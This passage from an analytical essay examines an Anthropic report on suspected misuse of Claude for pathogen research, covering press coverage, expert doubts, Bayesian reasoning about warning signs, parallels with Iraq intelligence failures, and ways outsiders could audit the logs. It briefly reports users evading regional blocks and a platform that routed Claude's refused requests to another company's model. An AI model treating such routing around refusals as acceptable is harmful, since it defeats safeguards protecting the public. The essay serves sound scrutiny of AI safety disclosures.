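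Some news outlets also reported the findings less cautiously than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models "to develop biological weapons". TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026), attributes to Anthropic a claim it had been careful not to make. McPhillips describes all 35 or so research efforts as potentially concerning.

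Representative Greg Casar treated the report as proof that the country needs a law. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Americans are "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and publishing them, but was troubled that no American policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks, a concern that applies whatever these scientists intended.

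Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, interviewed Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who raised the most careful doubts. Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons program. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. Another expert, unnamed in the article, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists getting around regional blocks to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

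Others suspected the company's motives. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it uncritically. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story published by WDBO, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report came out two days after one of the company's researchers announced his resignation over safety. The report also supports Anthropic's view that the most advanced biological abilities should be offered only to vetted users. None of this makes the cases false, but it is a reason to want outsiders to check them.

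### What hidden access says about purpose

Anthropic treats the scientists' efforts to hide as a warning sign. How much a sign should change anyone's mind depends on how much more common it is in weapons work than in ordinary research:

odds after = odds before × P(sign | weapons work) / P(sign | ordinary research)

A scientist in a blocked country has to get around Anthropic's controls to use Claude for any research. For such a user, the probability of evasion is 1 whether or not the research is for weapons, so the evasion doesn't change the odds that it is. Koblentz similarly said that secrecy can indicate a weapons program but can also reflect scientists' wish to use the best tools for their careers.

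Work at a military institute is stronger evidence of a weapons program. Suppose that one in a hundred projects of this kind served a weapons program, and that those projects were ten times as likely as the others to be at a military institute. Learning that a project was at a military institute would then raise the probability that it served a weapons program from 1% to about 9%. That would be ample reason to close an account, but a poor basis for accusing a government of breaking a treaty. The toxin researcher's request that Claude keep descriptions vague might also raise the probability, although scientists can have ordinary reasons to guard unpublished work.

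To do better than this, Koblentz would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons program. An outsider would need the names to check any of this.

### Compared with an intelligence assessment

Like an intelligence agency, Anthropic collected the raw material, interpreted it and chose what to publish, and it has not shared that material with the public. Readers therefore depend on one source they cannot examine, as the Americans did with Curveball. Anthropic and its critics agree that this research could have harmful uses, but neither side knows what it was for. Intended use was also the main uncertainty about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

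Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors disguise the purpose of their work, and that the scientists doing it may not know the purpose themselves. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This history is a fair reason for caution, but if a weapons program can look exactly like ordinary research, innocent-looking conversations can never clear anyone. The CIA reasoned in much the same way about the mobile laboratories that inspectors could not find. Unlike the CIA, however, Anthropic did not claim high confidence, and it acted on its suspicions by closing accounts, a much smaller step than going to war.

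Anthropic's report also has a better source than an informant's memory. Its chat logs record exactly what the users typed and what Claude answered, and they do not change when reread. A scientist who wants useful help has a reason to describe the work accurately.

Logs can still be misleading or incomplete. Users can lie, and Anthropic reports that someone it linked to the Chinese defence industry posed as an American manufacturer. In the orthopoxvirus case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one account. The chikungunya platform sent some of its traffic through a service that does not retain conversations, so Anthropic's records of it are probably incomplete. Logs also don't record what happened in the laboratory afterwards.

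### Who could check the logs

Anthropic could show the conversations to a trusted reader without publishing them. It has already let an outsider, METR, read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its February risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. User conversations are more sensitive because they belong partly to people who never agreed to a review, but Anthropic could remove names that the reader doesn't need.

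A virologist and a former weapons inspector, for example, could check whether the grant application named a military institute and whether Claude's help with bird flu was as limited as Anthropic says. To test its own judgement, Anthropic could also mix the five projects with the ordinary civilian ones from its 30-day search and ask these experts to pick out the worrying ones without knowing its choices. If they chose different projects, that would suggest the warning signs were weaker than Anthropic thought. Even full agreement would not prove what the scientists intended.

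Another AI company may have records of some of the same requests. The chikungunya platform was built to send refused requests to another company's model, though Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered. Anthropic says it shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The other model's developer could search its logs for matching requests, if it kept any, and a government could compare Anthropic's findings with what it already knows about the military institute.

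No government, institution or named laboratory is known to have publicly confirmed or denied any of the five cases. Chinese officials did comment on Anthropic that month, but ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covers their reply to the chief executive's call for limits on Chinese AI. The next day a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. According to *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China takes AI risks seriously and mentioned a new safety framework, but did not discuss any case.

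Anthropic had not said that any of the five cases was in China, so Guo had no specific accusation to answer. Iraq, by contrast, could deny that it had mobile laboratories and let inspectors in to look. A laboratory that recognised itself in Anthropic's report would have to identify itself to deny the claim.
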